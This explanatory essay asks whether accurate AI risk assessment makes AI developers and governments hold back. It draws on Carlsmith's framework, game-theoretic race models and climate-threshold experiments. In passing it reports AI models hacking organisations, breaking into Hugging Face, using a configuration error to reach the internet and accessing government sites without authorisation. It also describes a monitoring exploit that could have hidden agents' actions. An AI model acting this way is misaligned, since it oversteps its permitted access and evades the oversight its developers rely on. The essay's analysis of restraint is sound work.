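# Does accurate AI risk assessment lead developers and states to hold back?

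## What would it mean for a risk assessment to make someone hold back?

An AI risk assessment is a judgement of how likely and how severe the harm from building or using an AI system is. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI systems, assess their own models, and government institutes and independent testers assess them too. The harms range from misuse, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, to loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. Many plans for safe AI rely on a developer or government delaying, limiting or stopping a system once it learns the system is dangerous, which is called capability restraint. Whether accurate assessment leads to restraint depends partly on the strategic incentives developers and governments face, and can partly be judged from what they have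 done so far.

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith names three "security factors" on which a civilisation's success with very powerful AI depends. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation, his term for the capacity to make risk assessments, is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development involves. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, but writes on this subject in his own name.

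### Why knowing and stopping are separate abilities

Carlsmith builds the three factors into a simple model. Each developer has a capability frontier (F), the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range (S), the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep F from rising above S. Safety progress raises S, and restraint holds F down. Developers use risk evaluation to estimate where F and S are and where the next step would put them, but the evaluation itself changes neither, so a developer could know both values exactly and still let F rise above S.

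He also offers the analogy of an expedition entering a dark cave, where toxic slime covers parts of the rock and gives off poison gas when anything touches it. The explorers' heat-lamp, which melts slime safely, represents safety progress, and their weak flashlight, which shows some of the slime, represents risk evaluation. Restraint is their ability to stand still until the way is clear, which a brighter flashlight would not give them.

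The two abilities also improve by different means. Risk evaluation improves with better tests, forecasts and scientific understanding. For restraint, Carlsmith lists the caution of individual actors, limits on their computing power or money, mutual commitments that each side can verify, government enforcement, and social pressure such as protests and boycotts. In a later essay on restraint, he calls it an especially political problem because it depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions. He names political will as the first bottleneck.

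In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith suggests that better evaluation and forecasting can make individual developers more cautious, because they would better understand what a given step will lead to. He is also suspicious of plans to race to the edge and brake at the last second, because racing builds momentum. He therefore hopes that assessment will lead to restraint, but his model does not guarantee it.

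### Four steps from danger to restraint

For an assessment to end in restraint that does any good, four things have to happen:

1. Someone measures the danger correctly.
2. The person or body that decides believes the result.
3. The decision changes.
4. The change lowers the risk, even though others may continue.

A risk assessment can miss dangers because the monitoring it relies on has gaps. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's internal system had contained an exploit that could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anyone who judged those agents by the monitoring record alone could have underestimated the danger. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production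 safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a more general limit when he conceded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people are using it.

For an assessment to make an actor hold back, the actor must also believe the risks are real. Carlsmith describes an actor who does not believe this about misaligned AI. Such an actor will rush ahead whatever its rivals do, and would not even want everyone to slow down together. More testing of the same kind may not change its mind. Belief also matters a great deal for developers who take the risks seriously. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he thinks AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would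 stop". That promise depends on the company's leaders changing their minds, which is less definite than a test result.

A decision-maker can also accept a finding and carry on. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations, which staff discovered when they reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company plainly believed the finding, since it published it. Yet it kept releasing new models and paused general releases only at the end of November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This is roughly what a failure at the third step looks like from outside, though the July finding may not have called for a halt, and the company may have changed other practices because of it. Carrying on can also be rational.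 In a game between two countries that Carlsmith works through, a side that expects its rival to rush has strong reason to rush too.

Anthropic's delay in releasing the first version of Claude is an example of failure at the last step. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held the model back for roughly six months, partly because it was unsure of the model's safety properties and partly because it did not want to be the one to "kick off a race". OpenAI soon released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. The delay may well have made Claude safer, and Amodei credits it with setting the company's culture.

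The fourth step also requires a calculation, because waiting carries risks too. Carlsmith assumes that an average person has a 0.75% chance of dying each year, and that something other than AI has a 0.1% chance each year of destroying civilisation or its prospects. Suppose that safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would remove both risks. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whether one counts civilisation's survival or the lives of people now alive. Carlsmith thinks reductions of that size would be quite easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades. In this model, someone who means to build the system eventually has no reason to wait a year if the risk would stay at 20%, but does if it would fall from 3% to 1%. An assessment can therefore guide the decision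 to hold back only if it estimates how much delay would reduce the risk, as well as how high the risk is now.

### One actor or many

Whether restraint lowers the total risk depends a good deal on who takes part. Carlsmith distinguishes individual restraint, which one actor can exercise alone, from collective restraint, in which several actors slow down because of their dealings with each other or with an outside authority.

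Individual restraint takes two main forms. In "burning a lead", a developer that is far enough ahead slows down and spends the time on safety without falling behind. In "dropping out of the race", a developer slows or stops even though it will fall behind. It might do so because the risk of going on is too high, or because it refuses to be the one that causes a catastrophe even if somebody else will. It might also hope to ease the pressure on its rivals, or want to follow the policy it wishes everyone in its position would follow.

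A company that is ahead can use up its lead by slowing down, and any company can drop out of the race. The great advantage of both is that they don't need anyone else's consent. But slowing down gives a company only as much extra time as the length of its lead, and if every company races to gain a lead it can use this way later, nobody's lead may be very long. Dropping out leaves the remaining companies as dangerous as they were, except to the extent that the company that left helps them by publishing safety research.

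Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with one tenth of the leader's computing power would need a little over three halvings (log₂10 ≈ 3.3), or a little over two years, to catch up with a leader that stood still. A rival with one hundredth would need about four and a half years. Progress could slow if the pause cut back research in general, or speed up if AI systems took over more of the research. The leading companies are much closer together. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Amodei described a six-week delay as significant given the competition.

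Collective restraint would stop competitors from racing ahead when one company slows down, but it requires a risk assessment that convinces more than that one company. Under the kind of domestic regulation Carlsmith favours, a developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that its system is acceptably safe, and could not proceed until a neutral third party certified that the case met clear standards. He is comparatively optimistic about this within one country, but sees no obvious neutral party between rival states. Inspectors would need access to technical secrets to judge a safety case, and each government would expect those secrets to reach its adversaries. He also worries that international restraint could concentrate power in a single project or cede ground to authoritarian governments. Amodei cites the risk of ceding ground as one of his reasons for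 opposing a pause in AI development.

### From added safeguards to halted training

Forms of holding back can be ranked by how much of the danger they leave in place. The weakest is adding safeguards, where the developer still releases the model but uses filters or training to make it refuse certain requests. Amodei described this approach at the Council on Foreign Relations for models that could help an unskilled person make a biological weapon. He said Anthropic would block a narrow range of dangerous tasks and keep the product commercially viable.

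Limiting access goes further, because the developer restricts who may use a finished model, or for what. Anthropic is trying such a rule on its own staff. For 14 days after the company trains a model that advances its capabilities, they may not use it in research on future models. Business Today notes that safety work can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model is used to improve its successors.

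When a developer delays a release, the public gets nothing for the time being. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

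Halting training is the strongest form of holding back, because it delays the creation of the more dangerous system. This matters when the danger arises before release. The week before it announced the Astra delay, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Keeping that model from customers would not have prevented the incident.

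The ranking is by kind of restraint, not by how long it lasts or how much is given up. OpenAI's halt in training ended on 1 October, so it lasted a week and a half at most, while Anthropic held back the first Claude for half a year. A single announcement can also combine several kinds of restraint. Anthropic's decision of November 2026, reported in the news as a "pause", put off the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve, moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and let smaller-scale research and development continue.

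### The counterfactual test

An assessment mattered only if the decision would otherwise have been different, so even the strongest restraint does not show that an assessment caused it. The size of its effect is the difference between what a developer did after it learned of a danger and what it would have done if nobody had looked for the danger, or if the assessment had found none. That difference might be six weeks of training time. This comparison can also reveal effects that a list of delays would miss, such as a model released on schedule but with safeguards it would not otherwise have had.

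Outsiders see only D₁ and must infer D₀ from circumstances and motives. This is hard because a company that delays a model usually has several motives.

Anthropic's delay shows how hard this is. Amodei said that the company would use the time to improve alignment, roughly how well a model's behaviour fits its users' intentions and human values. It would also tighten security around the model's weights, the learned settings that a thief would need to copy it. Tighter security protects the public, but it also protects the company's most valuable property. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes the other pressures of that month. Anthropic had just listed its shares on the stock market. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters, several prominent safety researchers had broken with it, and a coalition organised by the Center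 for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

That rise does not prove a commercial motive, since the managers could not know how investors would react. Amodei also says that the delays are costly and that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead many times. Still, if investors reward caution, a company's caution is weaker evidence that it has sacrificed anything for safety.

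It is also hard to say which assessment to test. Amodei called the delay proactive and denied that any incident had triggered it. If so, it came from a general judgement about risk, and D₀ is Anthropic without that judgement, which is hard to imagine clearly. Industry insiders had been sharing rumours that the company had found a way to use AI against encryption. Anthropic has not confirmed them, and some experts dismissed some of the claims as overblown. If the rumours are true, that specific discovery might explain the delay better than the public account does.

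OpenAI's decisions in September come closer to passing the test. Jain tied the Astra delay to a particular finding about the model, and Beaumont attributes it to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI also halted training, set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and then resumed, so the timing of the restart, at least, seems to have depended on the repairs. But a developer unconcerned about wider risks might have done some of the same things. OpenAI had legal reasons to act, since its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and it announced the Astra delay one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

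### Where knowledge of the danger comes from

Developers and governments learn of danger from three main sources, and the counterfactual test applies to each. The first is evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The 2023 essay *RSPs are pauses done right* distinguishes capabilities evaluations, which test whether a model could do a task if it tried, from safety evaluations, which test when it would. The essay says careful engineering can make capabilities evaluations reliable, a more confident view than Amodei's.

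An advantage of evaluations is that a developer can decide beforehand how it will respond to the result. In an if-then commitment, the developer commits to taking a stated precaution if a test shows a stated capability. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* presents the approach as elegant because much of the debate over AI policy comes down to differing intuitions about how fast AI will advance, and a commitment tied to a test doesn't require settling that first. The commitment also makes D₀ easier to estimate, because the developer has put on record what it would do in either case.

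A warning shot is a real event, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger people had only predicted. It mostly affects the second of the four steps, since something that has already happened is hard to dismiss as speculation. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator thezvi (2026) writes that until that hack he would have called it premature to force developers to slow down.

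The remaining source is agreement among experts, which can influence decision-makers who cannot judge the technical evidence themselves. Such agreement is hard to measure. In the letter that thezvi discusses, 1,095 employees of frontier developers asked for the ability to slow AI development. He estimates from LinkedIn figures that they are about 4% of a workforce of some 26,000. He adds that the best-known employees signed at a much higher rate, apparently because the organisers concentrated on senior people. The other 96% may have disagreed, kept quiet to protect their jobs, or never been asked to sign.

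## How dangerous must a system look before a competitor stops?

A developer that believes a report of danger may still have reason to continue, because if it stops and its competitors don't, it may lose the race and suffer the same catastrophe anyway. Economists and philosophers have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out how high the risk must be before stopping is in a competitor's own interest. Some find a level that would be enough, while others find that no level would. Most of the difference comes from whether they assume that one side can lower the danger by stopping alone.

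### Two kinds of race

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In the original, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve more time than if both had kept silent. If the AI race works this way, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

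In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag only if the other will too. The game has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither player gains by changing its choice alone. In the AI version, these are mutual racing and mutual restraint, and both sides prefer mutual restraint.

Carlsmith uses a game between two countries to argue that the AI race may be a stag hunt. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere between your country leading and the rival leading. If the rival rushes, you should rush too, because being first lowers the risk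 and gives you a better world if people survive. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and leading the world may not be worth that much.

In such a game, each country's choice depends heavily on what it expects its rival to do. Carlsmith warns that a country can cause its rival to defect by treating defection as inevitable. But his numbers don't include how much each country values leading, so they don't show how much danger it takes to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

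### A worked threshold

This example uses invented values to find that point. For each side, survival is worth 1 under its own lead and 0.3 under the rival's, and catastrophe is worth 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so survival is worth 0.65 to each on average. The risk of catastrophe is p if one or both sides race, and 10% if both hold back. If both hold back, each side gets 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585.

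If a rival is racing, racing too gives 0.65(1 − p), and holding back gives 0.3(1 − p). The chance of survival, 1 − p, is the same either way, so racing is better whether p is 5% or 95%. News that raises p for everyone therefore never changes the best response to a racing rival.

If its rival holds back, a competitor gets a payoff of 1 − p from racing and 0.585 from also holding back. Mutual restraint therefore becomes stable once p exceeds 41.5%.

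| Risk from racing | Both race | You race alone | You alone hold back | Both hold back | Game | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.585 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| 50% | 0.325 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.585 | Stag hunt | 67% |
| 70% | 0.195 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.585 | Stag hunt | 27% |

The last column shows how likely your rival must be to hold back before you should too. At a 50% risk you would have to be about two-thirds sure that it will, but at 70% just over a one-in-four chance is enough. An accurate report of great danger can therefore make restraint easier even if you expect the same behavior from your rival, but it can't make restraint the right response to a rival that is certain to race.

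The 41.5% threshold depends heavily on the values assigned to the outcomes. If catastrophe is valued at −1 instead of 0, the threshold falls to about 26%, and at −9 it falls to about 13%. It cannot fall below 10% in this example, because mutual restraint still carries a 10% risk of catastrophe.

The forum essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes instead that a mutual pause carries no risk, because nobody builds the system. If winning is worth W and catastrophe is a loss of D, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 10% for a leader who considers catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% for one who considers it 99 times as bad. Two leaders who accept the same risk estimate can therefore reach opposite decisions. A commenter on the essay noted that winning could be worth a great deal to a leader who hopes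 superintelligence will save them from ageing and death.

### What could stop a competitor whose rival is racing?

The example assumes that your own racing adds no danger once your rival races. That may be wrong because, as Carlsmith points out, one side's attempt to align its AI could fail independently of the other's. Suppose each racer brings its own separate risk p, so that both survive a mutual race with probability (1 − p)². If your rival races, racing gives you 0.65(1 − p)², while holding back gives you 0.3(1 − p). Holding back is better once p exceeds about 54%, so an assessment above that level can make a competitor stop even if its rival keeps racing, and mutual restraint becomes the only stable outcome.

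News about a developer's own system also affects its decision differently from news about AI in general. Suppose only the winning system's risk matters, and the rival's system carries a 20% risk. A developer should then drop out if its own system's risk is above 76%. That threshold is very high, but when a risk is common to both systems, no level of it is high enough to justify dropping out.

A leader with time to spare can have reason to wait at a much lower level of risk. Suppose it can build now at a 50% risk, or wait and reduce its own risk to 30%. If waiting is sure to preserve the lead, it raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.7. If a rival whose system still carries a 50% risk might overtake the leader, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of being overtaken is below 36%. A risk assessment is therefore more likely to change a developer's decision when the developer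 is comfortably ahead.

A rival that doesn't believe the assessment makes restraint less likely. Suppose the true risk from racing is 50%, but the rival thinks the risk is 5% whatever anyone does. It calculates an expected value of 0.95 for racing against a restrained opponent and about 0.62 for restraint, so it races. You expect it to race, so you race too, even though you believe the assessment.

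Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that a single reckless competitor can set the level of risk for everyone. In his model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and looser restrictions make it stronger in the contest. Catastrophe follows if the loosest restrictions pass an unknown threshold. A player that is stricter than its most reckless rival loses strength without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match. In every pure-strategy equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restriction. The stable levels depend only on the preferences of the player that most values winning, so convincing all the others of the danger would not change those levels.

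### A race in which the size of the disaster doesn't matter

The finance scholar David Tan applies similar reasoning to the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all human cognitive work. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a revision of a December 2025 paper called *The Suicide Region*, considers two players, each of which could deploy first. The system has a value V and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability π, and if it isn't, both players suffer a loss D. The second player gets a share S of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The payoffs are:

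- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player faces the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, whether it leads or follows, so the loss doesn't affect its choice between the two. Players deploy as soon as V reaches I/[(1 − 2S)π]. A player that considered only whether deployment was worthwhile in itself would wait until V reached [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

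As an invented example, suppose deployment costs 1, the chance of safety is 80%, the winner takes everything and the loss from catastrophe is 10. Players deploy once the system is worth 1.25, although deployment isn't worthwhile until it is worth 3.75. If the system is worth 2, the leader expects to lose 1.4 and the follower expects to lose 2, so each would rather lead. If the loss from catastrophe rises to 100, deployment isn't worthwhile until the system is worth 26.25, but players still deploy at 1.25.

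Tan concludes that the prospect of a more severe catastrophe does not deter the race, but a risk assessment also estimates how likely a catastrophe is. In Tan's model, evidence that catastrophe is more likely can cause some delay, though only because the leader becomes less likely to recover its investment. If new evidence cut the chance of safety from 80% to 50%, the value at which players deploy would rise from 1.25 to 2.

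The effect can reverse if each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, and a player then deploys sooner the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be. This is because leading has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", equal to the loss from a catastrophe (D) times the difference in safety. With a 10-percentage-point difference, like the one in Carlsmith's game, a loss of 10 adds 1 to the value of leading, and a loss of 100 adds 10.

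Tan's strongest assumption is that somebody will deploy. He assumes by default that the rival accelerates, and leaves out the possibility that both hold back. He acknowledges the contrast with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, published by the RAND Corporation, in which both sides choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The two results are compatible, like the two halves of the worked example, because Tan computes the reply to a rival that races, while the RAND model also covers the reply to one that holds back.

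He expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. He proposes changing the payoffs, either by making only the deployer bear the consequences of an unsafe release or by guaranteeing the loser part of the prize. If the two sides shared the prize equally, neither would have a reason to hurry.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are much more hopeful. They model two states that each decide whether to race or to pause. They assume that a state that pauses and wins has no risk of catastrophe, while one that races and wins has a 15% risk, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. The choice depends mainly on C, the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the benefit of a safe win. It also depends on how far ahead one state is, how large the winner's advantage is, and how uncertain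 the technology is.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas give two thresholds for C in a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states with low uncertainty. Both states race when C is below about 1.6, a range they call "Preemption". Between about 1.6 and 8.9, which they call "Trust", the states are in a stag hunt, where a mutual pause is stable but each state should race if the other does. Above about 8.9, which they call "Safe Harmony", each state should pause even if the other races, so both pause.

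Greater uncertainty about the technology lowers both thresholds, because cutting corners then adds less to a competitor's chance of winning. Doubling the uncertainty parameter lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller advantage for the winner also lowers both thresholds.

An unequal race has a fourth possible outcome, "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. If the leader would win nine times in ten when both follow the same policy, this happens when C is between about 1 and 3.7. The leader has enough of an advantage to be careful, but the laggard's best hope is to cut corners. So even if both sides accept the same risk assessment, it may restrain only the leader.

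These states can sometimes gain from pausing alone because the rival doesn't always win when they do. At the low level of uncertainty, a state that pauses while an equally capable rival races still wins about 18% of the time, and wins safely. A pause of this kind looks more like careful development than a moratorium. The assumption that pausing removes all risk is also generous, and Carlsmith's 10% seems more realistic to me than zero for a slower race.

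Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of national AI safety institutes. None of this evidence measures C, which is how a government weighs catastrophe against victory. Roussel and colleagues also concede that room for a moratorium currently appears limited. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be built safely.

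### Does it matter how many are racing?

In the worked example, extra competitors make restraint harder. If all N equal competitors hold back, each has a 1/N chance of leading, while one that races alone is still certain to win. Mutual restraint is stable only when the risk exceeds 41.5% with two competitors, 52% with three and about 60% with five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms mean more danger, but for a different reason. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago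 Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Polborn's earlier model gives the opposite result. In that model, risk is highest with two competitors, at least when winning is worth fairly little compared with survival. With many competitors, slightly loosening restrictions is less likely to decide who wins, so each competitor gains less from doing it. Risk in that model depends only on the loosest restrictions anyone chooses, and caution costs no money. In the 2026 model, safety competes with speed for the same resources. The newer assumption fits AI companies better, since they must divide computing power and staff between the two. Still, the conflicting results show that the number of competitors is not enough to predict how they will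 respond to danger.

The 2026 model also leaves more room for voluntary restraint than Tan's. A firm that credibly commits to moving slowly and spending more on safety gives its competitors a reason to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A private resolution to be careful would not have the same effect.

### Whether stopping alone buys any safety

Much of the disagreement over self-interest is about what a competitor gains by stopping while others continue. In Tan's model, it gains no protection. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, a leader that stops gains some protection, at least for a while. Their model has two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, so a leader that pauses at the limit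 of that knowledge protects both firms until its rival catches up.

The firms in this model care only about their own profits, which a disaster would end, and whether they hold back depends on how likely racing is to cause one. In one of the paper's examples, safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed, and a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them. If racing causes disasters at a rate below 0.5 per unit of time, lasting mutual restraint is not an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may end up either racing or keeping pace with safety. Above 1, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains more from a brief period of safety than it loses from a smaller lead. These results assume that the firms can see each other's progress, and hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain.

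Danger also deters firms when a firm that deploys loses more from a failure than one that waits. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release a product early or test it first, and can withdraw it if it proves unsafe. A firm that releases an unsafe product is liable for part of the harm, while its rival can learn from the failure. When the probability that the product is unsafe is low, the firms rush to release. As it rises, too few firms release because each hopes to learn from the other, and when it is high enough, neither releases early. The model fits faulty products better than it fits extinction, after which no firm could withdraw its product or learn from the failure.

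The timing of an assessment also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that is only slightly ahead of safety may pause until safety catches up. A leader that is already far ahead prefers to keep racing, even at a level of risk that would have persuaded it to stop earlier. The pause would be long and would sacrifice a lot of growth, and the leader's existing systems would remain dangerous throughout.

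## Do people in experiments hold back when told the danger?

Game theory predicts what self-interested players should do when they learn of a danger. Economists and psychologists have tested these predictions by paying people to play games and varying what the players know. Most of these experiments simulate climate change, where countries must cut emissions together to avoid a tipping point. One simulates a race between two technology companies. In the climate games, people usually cooperate well if they know exactly where the tipping point is, and often badly if they don't. In the race, raising the stated risk from 60% to 90% made no measurable difference to how safely people played.

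### Knowing how bad and knowing where

A risk assessment can be uncertain about how much harm a catastrophe would do or what would trigger it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested both kinds of uncertainty in a game about avoiding a climate threshold. When players knew where the threshold was, fear of crossing it made cooperation almost certain. They still cooperated when they were unsure how much damage crossing it would do, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where it was.

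The difference comes from how much one player can achieve alone. Suppose ten players must contribute 150 poker chips between them, or each will lose €15. If the other nine have contributed 135, you must contribute 15 to prevent the loss. If nobody knows whether the loss will be €10 or €20, and both are equally likely, your last chip still saves you €15 on average, so you have the same reason to contribute it. But if nobody knows how many chips the group needs, your last chip will probably make no difference, because the group either has enough already or will fall short anyway. That makes you much more tempted to keep it.

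This argument is about the spread of the estimates, but their average also matters. An assessment that raised the expected loss from €15 to €150 would make each chip worth ten times as much, and could change the decisions of players who were unsure where the threshold lay.

### How much doubt cooperation can survive

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how much doubt about the threshold a group should be able to tolerate and tested the answer on students at the University of Magdeburg. The students played in groups of ten, and each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the group's total fell short of the threshold, every member lost €15. Players also held €20 that they could not spend on chips, so nobody could finish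 with a loss. The instructions did not mention climate change.

The cheap chips could bring a group to 100 at most, so reaching a threshold above that took expensive ones. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range that is R chips wide. Once the group's total is inside the range, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/R. If a catastrophe costs each player X, the chip is worth X/R to the person who buys it. An expensive chip costs c = €1 and pays its buyer back b = €0.05, so its net cost is €0.95. Buying it is in the player's own interest if X/R is at least c − b, which means:

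R ≤ X/(c − b) = 15/(1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8

If the range is narrower than 15.8 chips, the game is a stag hunt, and full cooperation can be an equilibrium. With a wider range, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute, even though the group would still gain from cooperating. With a range of 20 chips, for example, an extra chip is worth €0.75 to its buyer but €7.50 to the ten players together.

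The experiment had five versions with 100 students each, and the average threshold was 150 in every version. The results for the known threshold and for the widest range came from the 2012 study.

| Threshold | Value of an extra chip to its buyer | Average group total | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 if it completes the total | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
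| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 for certain, 6 with a chance of 30–80% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 117.4 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 112.9 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 77.2 | None for certain, 1 with a 7% chance | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between a 10-chip and a 20-chip range of possible thresholds, as the theory predicted. Each version had only ten groups, but the differences between versions on either side of that point are too large to be due to chance. When the threshold was between 140 and 160 chips, the most generous group contributed 139, one short of the lowest possible threshold.

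Those groups could have guaranteed safety for only 50 cents more per player. With a known threshold of 150, full cooperation leaves each player with €32.50, counting the €20. With a threshold between 140 and 160, the group can guarantee safety by contributing 160 chips, which leaves each player with €32. If nobody contributes, each ends up with €16. Yet when the threshold was uncertain, the number of groups that achieved safety fell from eight to none.

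The players' promises gave little sign of this. Before contributing, each player proposed a group target and announced a pledge, neither of which was binding. As doubt about the threshold grew, the average pledge rose slightly, from 14.7 chips to 15.8, while the average contribution fell from 15.1 to 7.7. In a questionnaire, players on the wrong side of the dividing line mostly said they had chosen their pledges to encourage others to contribute. This gap between pledges and contributions is a good reason to judge AI developers more by what they do after a warning than by what they promise.

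Uncertainty can also make people too optimistic. Barrett and Dannenberg cite experiments in which players draw from a shared stock of unknown size and get nothing if they together take too much. The less certain the players are about its size, the larger they think it is and the more they take.

The figure of 15.8 is specific to this game because it depends on the ratio between the loss and the cost of preventing it. Multiplying every sum of money by a million would not change it. If only the loss were ten times larger, the dividing line would move to about 158 chips, and full cooperation would be stable even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. On this reasoning, people who think an AI catastrophe would be vastly worse than a delay should be able to cooperate despite much more doubt about where the danger begins. The 2014 experiment didn't test this prediction of the model,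 because Barrett and Dannenberg kept the loss at €15 throughout.

In AI, the threshold would be something like the level of capability beyond which developers lose control of a system, and nobody can locate it to within 10%. An if-then commitment gives developers a known threshold, but people choose it, and the real danger may begin below or above it. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that where science can't reduce the uncertainty enough, countries need ways to enforce cooperation, and they give the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a good example.

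### Warnings that come halfway through

Each group in the 2014 experiment made a single decision and had the same information throughout. In reality, people get warnings after they have already been acting on worse information. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether a warning still works when it comes late. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia, who played in groups of six for ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 a round. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90% of what they had kept.

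Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 or $108–$132. The midpoint stayed at $120, so the warnings made the danger clearer without making it greater or closer.

The less precise warning had no effect, even though it removed 70% of the uncertainty. The more precise one removed 90%, and contributions rose sharply in the second half of the game. These groups contributed about as much as groups that had known the threshold from the start, and were more than twice as likely to avoid catastrophe as groups that received no warning. People can therefore recover from a bad start if the new information is precise enough, although Hurlstone and colleagues stress that even the more precise warning did not work reliably.

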